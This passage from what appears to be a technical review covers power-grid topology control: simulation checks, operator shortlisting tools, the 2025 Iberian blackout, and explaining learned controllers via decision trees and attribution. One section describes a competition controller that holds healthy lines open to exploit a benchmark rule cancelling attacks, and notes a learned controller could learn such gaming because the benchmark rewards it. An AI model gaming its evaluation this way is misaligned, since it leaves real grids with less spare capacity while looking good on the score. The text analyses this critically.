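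Their other tests give some idea of what simulation contributes. OptimCVXPY, an existing program that optimises redispatch, curtailment and storage with the DC approximation, completed only 70 of 764 practice scenarios on its own, while doing nothing completed 152. The full controller completed 706 with OptimCVXPY among its sources of proposals, and 631 without it. The program's proposals were therefore useful when the controller simulated them before using them. Some of the improvement over OptimCVXPY alone must come from the controller's other parts, since the controller could also switch lines and substations.

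A programming error shows the benefit of a second, more exact calculation. On the competition's platform, the controller kept using the sensitivity factors of the initial topology, so it may have overlooked good candidates. But the AC simulation used the current topology, so the outdated factors could not by themselves make a bad candidate pass this check.

### Healthy lines held open

This is also the controller that opens healthy lines to avoid simulated attacks. The simulated opponent can attack 22 lines, divided into lists for three regions. Attacks in each region are due about 32 hours apart and last two hours on average. The benchmark cancels an attack if any line on that region's list is already out.

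Krame Kadurha and colleagues deliberately took advantage of this rule. They chose one line in each region and had the controller open all three whenever the highest loading was 0.95 or less, and keep them open unless the grid became overloaded. They described this policy in their abstract and stated that it depends on the benchmark's rule. They also warned that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the lost redundancy.

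To measure the effect, they ran the controller on the same 764 practice scenarios with and without opening these lines.

| | Opening the lines | Not opening them |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 706 | 679 |
| Attacks that took place | 62 | 2,378 |

The policy prevented about 97% of attacks but raised the completion rate by only 3.5 percentage points, so the controller must have been able to survive most attacks anyway. The controller completed 60 scenarios only with the policy and 33 only without it, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). Still, the 33 losses suggest that holding lines open sometimes does harm.

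The controller does not simulate opening these lines before it opens them. Its designers used earlier simulations to choose lines whose loss caused little loading on average, but they acknowledge that opening one may be unsafe at a particular moment. An operator could simulate the plan first. Suppose the simulation shows that opening the three lines raises the highest loading from 0.70 to 0.78, and that the worst single outage would then raise it to 0.93. The plan would pass both the basic check and N-1 security. But on a real grid, having one line out does not protect the rest of its region from a storm, so the operator would give up spare capacity for no benefit.

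The plan's benefit comes from the program that schedules attacks, which is not part of the power flow and is left out of the controller's own simulations, so a longer or more accurate flow simulation would not solve this problem. Comparing the plan with doing nothing would give the operator a clue, because in this example the plan makes every predicted figure worse. But a useful preparation can look just as pointless. The same controller also rearranges a substation up to an hour before a scheduled line outage, which can be sensible on a real grid. To tell the two apart, the operator has to know what event the action prepares for and whether such an event could happen.

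People designed this policy, but a learned controller could arrive at something similar by trial and error, since the benchmark rewards it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues also ran a simple program that only reconnected lines, which is normally good practice. It faced 3,513 attacks and completed 92 scenarios, while doing nothing led to 1,226 attacks and 152 completed scenarios, because every reconnection exposed the region to attack again. Training under these rules would therefore favor leaving lines disconnected, even if nobody had written down a reason to do so.

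Testing a controller's policy on a few scenarios may not show whether it works. One controller could switch to a second set of lines if that set did clearly better in ten trial scenarios. In the validation phase, the second set led by 16.5 points in the trial and the controller adopted it, but the overall score rose by only 0.78, which was within the noise. In the final phase, the second set was 4.2 points behind in the trial, so the controller kept the first.

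### What a simulation can miss

A ten-minute, two-step simulation can show an overload but end before the line is disconnected, because the competition lets a moderate overload last for several steps. When a line is already overloaded, the controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore also simulates some actions for 40 minutes. Without this extra check, it completed 688 practice scenarios instead of 706. The problem was worse before scheduled outages. Configurations that looked best one step after the outage often failed later, so the designers preferred configurations that had survived the same outage in full simulations of past scenarios. Meppelink, Rajaei and Cremer (2025), in *A hybrid curriculum learning and tree search approach for network topology control*, likewise criticize safety checks that consider only an action's direct effect, and use tree search to simulate what could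 follow.

A plan can also use up a resource that the check does not measure. In the practice scenarios, some runs ended because the power stations had no room left to reduce their output. At the end of those runs, the stations could reduce output by a median of 79 MW in the next step, compared with 151 MW in completed runs. An operator who checked only the highest line loading would have had no warning of this problem.

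Forecasts add another uncertainty. The competition gives the controller one forecast for the next hour, with no range around it. If the simulation puts a line at 0.98 of its limit, the plan passes, but a small error in expected wind or demand can mean the line overloads in practice. Repeating the check with several plausible forecasts would show how much the result depends on the forecast, but it would take more computing time.

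Voltage and short-circuit currents also have limits. An AC calculation produces voltages, but the cost function above does not include them. Power flow calculations describe the grid after it has settled and leave out the seconds before that, when generators can swing against one another or protective equipment can disconnect them. NESO examined programs from six suppliers and found none that could handle line limits, voltage and stability together automatically, accurately and at the scale of a national grid. A control room therefore needs separate calculations for some of these limits, and a plan that passes one may still fail another.

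The grid model may be wrong. In 2023, Brazil's grid operator was unaware of risks on its grid because its models did not accurately represent the electronic equipment that connects wind and solar plants. According to EPRI, a single line then tripped and set off a cascade that cut power to about 30 million people. An N-1 check that used those models would not have revealed the danger.

Such errors are especially hard to find when the controller and the operator use the same model. If the model sets a line's limit too high, the controller will propose plans that overload the line, and the operator's check will pass them. Searching through hundreds of plans makes this more likely, because the plan with the lowest predicted loading is more likely than average to be one whose loading the model underestimates. The competition cannot test for this, since a simulator also stands in for the real grid.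 In a control room, operators can compare measured flows with predicted ones after each action and stop if the two differ, provided the plan leaves them enough time.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, measures that solved one problem on the Spanish grid made another worse. At 12:33, Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, concludes that several factors combined to cause it. The panel's two leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian grid companies that the blackout had not affected.

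In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. To stop these oscillations, operators in Spain and France followed a protocol that their companies had agreed. They reduced exports from Spain to France, reconnected lines in southern Spain and, as Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports, changed the operating mode of a direct-current link between the two countries. People made these decisions, so the case is evidence about control actions that interact, not about learned controllers.

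ENTSO-E confirms that the measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, which stayed within the operating range. Lower exports and additional lines both reduced the load on each line, and a lightly loaded high-voltage line produces more reactive power than it absorbs, which pushes voltage up. A check of line loading alone would therefore have rated the measures as an improvement, as would a cost function that rewards spare capacity.

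A check against Spain's voltage limits would probably have passed them too. By 12:32, the oscillations had died down and voltages were below 420 kilovolts, well under the Spanish limit of 435. But Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that power stations only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. They could therefore disconnect at or just above the highest permitted voltage, and some protective equipment was set to disconnect plants below those thresholds.

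Voltage then began to rise quickly. Generators disconnected, and each disconnection reduced the grid's ability to absorb reactive power, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more generators. The grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. A simulation in five-minute steps cannot show a cascade this short, and operators would have had no time to run one. The panel found that the oscillations and the measures against them contributed to the conditions for the blackout but did not directly cause it. Its simulations suggest that a larger reserve of equipment for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the blackout.

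Some of that equipment was installed but disconnected. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage. Operators had disconnected some of them by hand during the oscillations, when the voltage was temporarily low. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators did not have time to connect the rest. Disconnecting reactors had been a reasonable response to low voltage, but it left the grid with less protection against the high voltage that followed.

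Calculations made the day before also assumed, wrongly, that power stations would meet their legal obligations. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid company, states that its daily studies always assume this. ENTSO-E found that some conventional power stations had not followed voltage-control rules, although it leaves open whether they had exemptions. Red Eléctrica has an interest in stressing the power stations' failures. EPRI, whose review is more critical of how the grid was run, did its work for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain.

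EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors, reconnected 5 lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. A security program on a five-minute cycle would have run about twice during those 24 changes. EPRI worked from reports published before the panel's final one. Those earlier reports contained no information on which programs the Spanish control room had or whether any of them had predicted the voltage rise.

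## Limiting proposals to plans that people can compare

A computer can simulate a complicated plan in seconds, but the operator still has to understand the result. Some grid companies are therefore testing planning programs that aim for few switching changes as well as low line loading, and that offer several plans to compare.

*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* gives an example from a European grid company's planning data. The program keeps the best topology it finds for each combination of opened lines, split substations and elements moved between busbars, so it retains a simple topology even when a more complicated one scores better. It measures congestion by adding up the worst overload that an outage would cause on each line. The total was 2,637 MW before any switching. The best plan opened two lines and split two substations, which reduced the total to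 905 MW, but opening two lines without splitting anything reduced it to 918 MW. The 13 MW difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors, so operators would probably choose the simpler plan.

A very simple plan does not always exist. On a second company's grid, the program found no single action that helped, so operators would have had to consider at least two actions together. The simplest plans that helped either split two substations or split one and opened two lines, and they cut the total from 1,269 MW to about 160 MW.

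Time is another reason to offer operators only a few plans. German operators have about 45 minutes to choose topologies for the next day, and Belgian operators aim to finish in under 30. The program's designers set a 15-minute limit for producing the plans, so that operators would have time to review them.

### How GridOptions makes a shortlist

Viebahn and colleagues describe TenneT's GridOptions tool, which covers a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. The tool calculates the effects of every permitted topology instead of relying on training, so it is not a learned controller. But like one, it must present unfamiliar switching plans to people.

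The tool starts with the forecasts for each hour of the next day. It uses the fast DC approximation to calculate the line flows for every permitted topology in every hour, both with everything in service and after each single outage. A permitted topology has at most three open couplers and at least two lines or transformers on each busbar of a split substation.

This produces far too many results, so the tool looks for topologies that operators could leave in place for a long time. It first picks the topology that stays within limits for the most consecutive hours. Then it finds the hour covered by the fewest chosen topologies, adds the longest-lasting topology available for that hour, and repeats until every hour has enough options. The designers call this step Tetris selection.

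The tool turns topologies into plans by building a network of possible routes through the day. Each point on a route is a topology at a particular hour, and each move to the next hour has a penalty that combines line loading, open couplers and the amount of switching. A standard shortest-path method finds the route with the lowest total penalty. That route depends on how much weight each part of the penalty gets, so the tool repeats the search with many random sets of weights, some putting more emphasis on low loadings and others on little switching. It also adds plans that keep one topology all day.

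Finally, the tool groups the plans by the substations they change, which usually gives four or five groups. From each group it keeps the best plan for each objective, the best on average and a few with the fewest changes. That leaves 20 to 30 plans, and only these go through a full AC calculation in TenneT's existing operational software.

Operators see a table with a few rows for each plan. For every hour, it shows the highest loading with everything in service and after the worst outage, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Values above warning thresholds appear in yellow or red. Operators can then open a plan to see the effect of each outage, or a diagram of each altered substation in the style of their existing control software. In one example, keeping all couplers closed risked overloads in many hours, but switching two substations in the morning reduced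 this to one hour. Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

They also worried that a new set of plans every day would overwhelm operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The first version therefore used a fixed shortlist, which TenneT planned to update about once a month after going through new plans with the operators. Each day, the tool only recalculated how these plans would perform. This lets people do much of the checking without time pressure, but an unusual day may need a plan that is not on the list.

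*Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, Fuxjäger et al., 2025) compared fixed topologies with learned controllers on TenneT data. The controllers suggested a topology for each hour. For each possible number of changes in the day, a planning program then worked out when to make them to keep the worst N-1 loading as low as possible. This took four to seven minutes and gave operators a list of plans ranging from no changes to many. On 31 test days from the same period as the training data, the controllers always found a plan with no N-1 overload. On 181 later days, they did so more than 75% of the time, which was still better than choosing the best of four fixed topologies, including the reference topology and some that operators already used. Choosing from a fixed list therefore gave worse results, though a list of four topologies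 is very short. The weaker results on later days show that a learned controller can become less reliable as the grid changes.

### Comparing plans on four measures

The four quantities that Groeneveld and colleagues use to judge a day's plan come from TenneT's own criteria. For a plan s = (g₀, g₁, …, g₂₃), with topology g_t in hour t, they minimize:

Worst N-1 loading: LF₁(s) = max over t and b of u_b(g_t, t)

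Greatest topological depth: d(s) = max over t of (|BB(g_t)| − |BB(g̃)|)

Number of topology changes: w(s) = Σ 1{g_t ≠ g_{t−1}}, for t = 1 to 23

Hours away from the reference: z(s) = Σ 1{g_t ≠ g̃}, for t = 0 to 23

Here u_b(g_t, t) is the loading of line b after the worst single outage, |BB(g)| is the number of busbars in topology g, and g̃ is the reference topology. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

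To add the four measures into a single score, someone would have to decide how many percentage points of loading one topology change is worth. Pareto dominance avoids that decision. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of plans that no other plan dominates. The plans below are invented examples.

| Plan | Worst N-1 loading | Greatest depth | Changes | Hours away from reference |
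|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 125% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 108% | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 96% | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| D | 96% | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| E | 91% | 3 | 5 | 24 |

Plan C dominates plan D because it achieves the same loading in the same number of hours with less depth and fewer changes. The other four plans form the front. Plan A leaves the grid in its normal state but fails N-1 security badly, while plan E has the most spare capacity and requires the most switching. An operator who insists on N-1 security only has to choose between C and E, and must decide whether E's five percentage points of extra capacity justify three more changes and twelve more hours in an unusual configuration.

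Discarding D is safe only if the four measures cover everything that matters. If plan C required someone to operate a switch on site and nobody was available, D might be the better plan.

### Searching a whole day in blocks

On the day that Groeneveld and colleagues studied, each hour had between about 19,600 and 39,200 available topologies. Choosing one for each of the 24 hours gives roughly 10¹⁰⁶ possible plans, far too many to test. Their block algorithm still finds the complete front if the operator limits depth and the number of changes.

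The algorithm treats consecutive hours with the same topology as one block. An invented three-hour example shows why this helps. Its figures are worst N-1 loadings, and topologies X and Y each have a depth of 1.

| Topology | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 110% | 120% |
| X | 105% | 95% | 98% |
| Y | 95% | 97% | 104% |

With no changes, the whole day is one block, and the best topology for it is Y, which reaches 104% in its worst hour. With one change after hour 1, the reference is best for the first block (90%) and X for the second (98%), so the plan's worst loading is 98%. With one change after hour 2, Y is best for the first block (97%) and X for the second (98%), so the worst loading is also 98%. But this plan spends three hours away from the reference topology instead of two, so the plan that changes after hour 1 dominates it. A second change can't lower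 the worst loading, because no topology does better than 98% in hour 3.

The method works because a plan's worst loading is the highest loading in any of its blocks. The algorithm can therefore choose the best topology for each block separately and still get the best plan for that division of the day.

A full day has only 300 possible blocks, from single hours to all 24. The algorithm finds the lowest achievable loading for each block at each depth limit. It then tries every way of dividing the day into blocks, up to the permitted number of changes, and every choice of which blocks use the reference topology. It skips divisions where two neighbouring blocks both use the reference, since they are the same as one longer block. With at most five changes and a depth of at most 3, this leaves about 3.3 million combinations to evaluate. Finally, it removes the dominated combinations.

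Groeneveld and colleagues tried this on real TenneT data for a heavily congested day, when the reference topology's N-1 loading ranged from 100% to 144%. The algorithm found the complete front in under three minutes, though calculating the loadings of all the topologies beforehand took much longer. One plan reduced the worst loading to about 80%, with a depth of 3 and five changes. Other plans stayed below 100% with a depth of only 2, or with a single change. All the plans had to avoid the reference topology for the entire day because it was at or above its limit in every hour.

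The researchers also ran an evolutionary search for 30 minutes. This method keeps a collection of plans, combines and alters them at random, and retains the better ones. The best version of the search found nine of the 83 different combinations of scores on the front, and none of its plans had a loading below 100%. An operator who saw only these results might have concluded that switching could not solve the problem and paid for redispatch, even though a plan with one change would have been enough in the same model.

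### What a complete search can establish

A complete front can show whether a simpler plan would also avoid overloads, which simulating only the proposed plan cannot. Suppose a learned controller proposes a plan with four changes, a depth of 3 and a worst loading of 97%. The front shows the lowest loading that any plan with fewer changes or less depth could achieve. If none of those plans gets below 100%, no simpler plan in the set would have avoided the overloads. If one does, the operator has a good reason to reject the proposal.

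These scores measure simplicity only narrowly, though, because the number of changes doesn't reflect how many substations change at once. Plans with identical scores can therefore require very different amounts of work, and the 83 combinations of scores on the Dutch front represent 163,807,652 different plans. TenneT would also like to minimize the number of busbar operations between successive topologies, but the block algorithm would need a redesign to include this measure, which depends on the order of the topologies.

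Even a complete search can miss the best simple plan if it excludes some types of action. The Dutch search considered only busbar couplers. In the European example with a starting overload of 2,637 MW, the best plan that only split substations left 1,730 MW of overload, while opening two lines left 918 MW.

All the loadings on the Dutch front also depend on the DC approximation and on a single forecast for each hour. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* reports that, on one of its two grids, only 16.9% of the topologies proposed by the DC search passed the AC check. For many of the others, the AC calculation found no solution, and about a quarter did not improve the grid. Those grids were heavily loaded, so the pass rate could be higher elsewhere. The DC model can also wrongly reject a simple plan, which makes a more complicated one look necessary on the front.

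A varied list gives some protection against such errors, because another plan may work where the top one fails. Bannmüller, Arowolo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?*, using the European program's search method. In 50 congested situations on a 118-bus grid, the plan with the smallest predicted overload often raised the cost of redispatch, but the list usually contained another plan that lowered it. On a 793-bus grid, no plan on the list lowered the cost when the search had ranked plans by overload alone. Calculating the best redispatch for each topology during the search helped more than replacing the DC model with an AC one.

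An hourly plan also does not specify how to get from one topology to the next. *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) treats this as a separate planning problem, in which a program must find an order of switching and a series of generation changes that keep every intermediate state within limits. An operator who picks a plan from the front still has to check each transition.

### What a smaller menu costs

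Another way to simplify proposals is to give the controller fewer actions to choose from. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang tested how this affects a controller modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible moves.

Their controller starts a search when some line's loading exceeds 0.98. It builds a tree in which each branch is a possible action and each node is a later moment when the grid is again in trouble. To decide which branch to explore next, it picks the action a with the highest value of

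Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average reward that the action has led to so far, and P is a neural network's estimate of how promising the action is. N counts how often the search has tried an action in state s, and the sum runs over all actions b. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Actions that have done well score highly, and so do promising ones that the search has rarely tried. The controller simulates the chosen action, adds the result to the tree and starts again from the top, up to 250 times. Training makes the neural network favour the action whose branch kept the grid running longest.

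The test grid had 14 substations, and each run lasted up to four weeks of simulated time. The table shows the average share of the four weeks that the grid kept running. PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning method that does not search ahead.

| Controller | Share of the four weeks survived |
|---|---|
| No action | 10.5% |
| PPO, redispatch only | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching only | 40.3% |
| PPO, switching with added expert rules | 91.8% |
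| Tree search | 92.8% |
| Tree search with a simpler reward | 98.4% |

The simpler reward gave one point for every step the grid survived and nothing for low loadings. The figures for the last three controllers are the best results they reached during training, averaged over four attempts, so the figures somewhat overstate how well these controllers perform.

The researchers then varied the set of actions the controller could choose from. The grid allows 405 actions, but many are mirror images that swap the two busbars without changing any flows, and removing these leaves 203. Two stricter filters leave 142 and 82. The smallest set follows the rule of de Mol and colleagues, which excludes configurations where losing one line would cut off a busbar. The controller learned fastest and most steadily with 203 actions. The researchers think the stricter filters removed unusual configurations that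 the grid needed in extreme congestion. They compare the sets by training curves and give no survival figure for each, so the size of the loss is unclear.

The loss may also look larger than it would in a control room. The controller was rewarded for keeping the grid running and did not have to meet N-1 security, so it could raise its score with a configuration that would fail if one line were lost. A real operator might refuse to use such a configuration. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that their controller can also miss better actions because it searches a restricted set, so the problem is not limited to small grids or learned controllers.

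A smaller menu of actions reduces the number of possible plans but does not make each plan shorter. Not counting the option of doing nothing, 202 actions give 1,353,400 sets of three, and 81 actions give 85,320. Operators can more easily get to know each action in a smaller menu in advance, but when a plan combines three actions, they must still judge all three together. To limit that work, the controller would need a penalty or a cap on the number of actions in a plan.

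### Rejecting part of a plan

Sometimes an operator likes most of a plan but objects to what it does at one substation. GridOptions gives operators full control over the final choice, but Koster (2025) points out in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* that they cannot tell it what is wrong with a plan and get a corrected version.

Gardner and colleagues built a prototype in which an operator can confirm a switching action, edit it, forbid it or add a new one, and then run the optimisation again. For each hour, the operator can keep the topology fixed, allow a few alternatives or reopen the full set of options. The program reuses most of its earlier calculations, so rerunning it takes less time.

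The researchers demonstrated it on a 120-bus model of the German grid in 2037, for a twelve-hour period in December. The first optimisation reduced the cost measure by 47.3% compared with no switching. This measure covers redispatch and extra penalties for wasted renewable power. But the resulting plan used 76 switching actions, because the objective did not penalise them. In the second half of the period, the plan kept alternating between two topologies.

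The researchers suspected that these two topologies did nearly the same job, so they fixed each one in turn for the remaining hours, which raised the cost by at most 0.5%. They kept the better one, removed two more changes earlier in the day and edited one substation so that it would not need to switch. The final plan had 10 switching actions, compared with 76 in the first plan, and cost only 0.2% more. The program could not have found this plan by itself, because the edited topology was not among its original options.

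The demonstration shows how much unnecessary switching an optimisation's solution can contain when the optimisation isn't set up to avoid switching. Gardner and colleagues report no test with operators, so the demonstration doesn't show whether operators would find the improvements under time pressure. The prototype's diagrams also showed flows only with all equipment in service, so an operator could edit a substation without seeing what would happen after an outage.

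Recalculating is essential after even a small edit. In the demonstration, the cost in the seventh hour fell sharply although the grid's topology in that hour had not changed. Power stations can change their output only gradually, so changes in other hours had affected what they could produce in the seventh. An operator who deleted part of a plan and carried out the rest would be using generation settings that the program had calculated for a different plan.

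Operators may also find it easier to say which plans they prefer than to edit them. Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, tested a method that learns from such preferences, with formulas in place of real operators. Their program generated 100 plans costing at most 5% more than the cheapest. After a formula ranked them, the program generated 100 more, favouring the switching actions most typical of the top ten. This worked well when the formula gave higher ranks to plans with lower overloads. Ranking only ten plans and picking three gave slightly worse typical results but is a more realistic amount of work for a person.

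The method failed when the formula favoured plans close to the normal topology. The program had deliberately generated plans with varied switching, so almost none in its first set were simpler than the cheapest plan, and the program could learn nothing from the ranking.

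## Readable substitutes and explanations for a learned controller

A shorter plan takes less work to check, but an operator may still want to know why the controller proposed it. Even a small neural network can contain more than 65,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network ranked one action above another. Engineers can replace the network with a program that people can read, or keep it and add a method for explaining its choices.

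### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In an invented tree for a small grid, the first question might be whether generator G is on the lower busbar. If it is, the action is to do nothing. If not, the second question is whether line L3 is above 0.9 of its limit, and the action is either to do nothing or to move G, depending on the answer. Each end point is called a leaf.

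Distillation trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network, called the teacher. Engineers run the teacher in a simulator and record the states it meets and the actions it chooses. On a power grid, it makes sense to keep only the stressed states, because the right action in calm ones is usually to do nothing. A standard program then looks for the question about the state that best separates states with different actions, and repeats this within each resulting group until the tree reaches a size limit. Finally, the engineers let the tree run the simulated grid on its own.

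*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a learned controller, called the teacher. During training, the tree repeatedly takes control, and the teacher labels the states the tree reached with the actions the teacher would have chosen there. Without this step, one mistake could take the tree into states that the teacher never visited and that the tree was not trained on.

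They also showed that counting agreements can favour the worse tree. Suppose a teacher does nothing in 98 of 100 steps and prevents a blackout with its actions in the other two. A tree that never acts agrees with the teacher 98% of the time, and the grid fails. VIPER therefore trains more heavily on states with a high value of

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the future reward the teacher can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it first takes action a. The difference is large where the worst action would greatly reduce that reward. To get a perfect score on the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves), while a method that only counted agreements with the teacher needed 7,967.

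*Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier framework for extracting a decision tree from an emergency controller for power grids. Each test in an oblique tree can use a weighted sum of several measurements, which can make the tree smaller but each test harder to read.

### A tree that outlasted its teacher

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (June 2026), Dmitruka and Freivalds reported a test on a grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible actions. They trained a neural network with PPO for 200,000 steps, then ran it and kept only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each state, they drew three actions at random using the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear in the data with different actions. They then fitted a tree to this data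 with 100 leaves and a depth of 18, which means it asks at most 18 questions to reach an action.

On test states, the tree chose the teacher's top-ranked action 78.3% of the time and one of its top three 99.9% of the time. Dmitruka and Freivalds then ran each controller on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks. They also tested a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 larger trees.

| Controller | Episodes lasting one week | Two weeks | All three weeks |
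|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Neural network (teacher) | 72 | 53 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 85 | 72 | 59 |
| Random forest | 85 | 72 | 59 |

The tree could outperform the teacher it copied because the teacher had not finished learning and its choices were still partly random. Their entropy, a measure of randomness, had fallen from about 5.35 to 1.40 during training, equivalent to going from about 210 equally likely actions to about four. A teacher that draws its actions at random will sometimes pick a poor one even when it ranks a better one first. The tree always gives the same answer in the same state, usually the teacher's most common choice, so it avoids many of the teacher's occasional mistakes.

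Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest two further reasons. The tree learned only from stressed states, so it did not use up its few leaves on calm ones. Trees also work well with yes-or-no facts, such as which busbar an element is on, and on this grid those facts seem to be good predictors of which switching action will help.

A gap of 22 episodes in 100 is unlikely to be due to chance variation between episodes, but it comes from one teacher on one small grid. Dmitruka and Freivalds give no result for the teacher always taking its top-ranked action, so removing the randomness, rather than using a tree, might account for much of the gain. They caution that longer training or a different type of network could change the outcome.

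Episodes that a controller survived could also include risky moments. In one of the three plotted episodes, the tree finished the three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, but an operator might not have approved the action that led to this one. In another episode, all four controllers failed at about the same time.

### Can an operator audit the tree?

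The tree does make part of an operator's work easier. The teacher's two dominant actions in stressed states were a reconfiguration of substation 8, chosen about 2,700 times, and one of substation 3, chosen about 1,540 times. In a diagram of the tree's top three levels, a single box covers 89.6% of the samples and leads to the substation 8 action, though the box may split again at lower levels. Operators could study both actions at leisure and recognise them later.

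The rarer cases are harder. The teacher used 149 different actions in the recorded states, and a tree with 100 leaves can return at most 100, so distillation dropped at least 49 of them. In an unusual emergency, the operator may also have to follow one of the longest branches. *SPOT* (2025), which presents another way to train tree controllers, argues that people can follow a tree by hand if its size is limited. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees are too deep for a person to realistically work through the questions that led to an action, although a computer can always list them.

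The tree also relies on different inputs than the teacher does. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much worse the controller's choices became. The teacher depended most on line loadings, especially that of line 11, while the tree depended most on which busbar one particular element was on. This method can give misleading results when inputs are related, as line loadings and busbar positions are, but the difference was large.

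Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that operators think about switching in terms of busbars, so the tree's tests may suit them. But a tree that mostly tests busbar connections may not show which overload an action is meant to relieve. It could also be wrong if the same connections occurred with very different power flows.

Whether these differences matter depends on how the grid company uses the tree. If the tree replaces the network, its questions determine each action, so they explain it accurately. If the network stays in control and the tree is used to explain it, the tree describes a different action from the network's top choice in about one stressed state in five. If disagreements were independent, the tree would match all five top choices in a five-action plan only about 29% of the time (0.783⁵). In practice, disagreements probably cluster in unusual states, where an operator most needs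 the explanation.

Even a decision tree that matches the controller perfectly explains only one step at a time. It can show that the controller changes substation 3 because element 8 is on a certain busbar, but not that the change prepares for another one ten minutes later.

Dmitruka and Freivalds call the tree auditable, but they did not ask operators to read it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites earlier surveys recommending that researchers test every assumption about readability with the model's intended users, on their intended task. Because such studies are difficult, the paper proposes measuring a model's computing time and memory use instead. Researchers can use these measures to compare two trees, but not to determine whether an operator would spot a bad action in either.

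### Explaining the network itself

A company that keeps the neural network can try to explain the network's individual choices. This research is still new in energy systems. In *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations*, Butt and Schäfer (2024) found 64 publications on explainable AI and energy systems from 2020 to 2023, up from four in the previous decade, and few of them dealt with reinforcement learning. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) still lists redispatch and congestion management as future work.

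**Feature attribution** gives each input a share of the credit for a decision. A popular method, SHAP, compares the controller's output with and without each input, in every combination, and averages the differences. Suppose a controller gives these scores to splitting a substation:

| Heavily loaded lines | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| A only | 4 |
| B only | 4 |
| A and B | 10 |

Line A's share is ½(4 − 2) + ½(10 − 4) = 4, and line B's is the same. Together they account for the full rise from 2 to 10. But an operator who saw only the two shares could conclude that A alone would raise the score by 4, when it would raise the score by 2. The operator could not tell from the shares that the controller mainly responds to both lines being loaded at once.

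In *Data-driven active corrective control in power systems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues applied Deep-SHAP, a faster version of SHAP, to a redispatch controller on a 36-substation grid. Most of them worked at a Chinese grid company. In one test, a fault overloaded line 25, and the controller changed the output of power stations to relieve it. Deep-SHAP ranked line 25 as the most important input, followed by line 24, which was at 90% of its limit.

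It is reassuring that the controller took the overloaded line into account, but an operator would already know about the overload, and the ranking does not explain why the controller chose those power stations rather than others. Li and colleagues warn that SHAP values show relationships the controller has learned from data, which need not be causal. They report no test with operators.

Attribution may be more useful to the engineers who build the controller. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) plots SHAP values for an industrial compressed-air controller across many situations to check that its response to each input is physically plausible. Engineers can run this check before the controller enters service, when no operator is waiting for an answer.

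**Counterfactual explanations** describe what would have had to be different for the controller to choose another action. For example, an operator might learn that the controller would have left a substation unchanged if line L4 had been at 86% of its limit instead of 93%. This is closer to how a colleague might explain a decision, and it lets the operator judge whether the difference should matter.

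But the explanation has to describe a grid state that could exist. If three identical parallel lines carry 80 MW each, the flow on one cannot drop to 60 MW while demand and the flows on the other two stay the same. A method that changes one number at a time can therefore produce impossible states, and the controller's behaviour in those is weak evidence of how it behaves in real ones.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (2025), Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini call explainability an open challenge and plan to develop counterfactuals for grid controllers. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise found few counterfactual methods for learned controllers of any kind. Distilling a controller into a decision tree could help. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) proves that a computer can efficiently find the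 smallest input change that alters a single decision tree's answer, whereas the same problem is intractable for some other models that look just as simple.

**World-model explanations** start from the action a person expected. A world model is a network trained to predict how a situation changes after an action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second network that works backwards. It takes the expected action and the state this action would lead to, and generates a picture of the earlier state that would have gone with that action.

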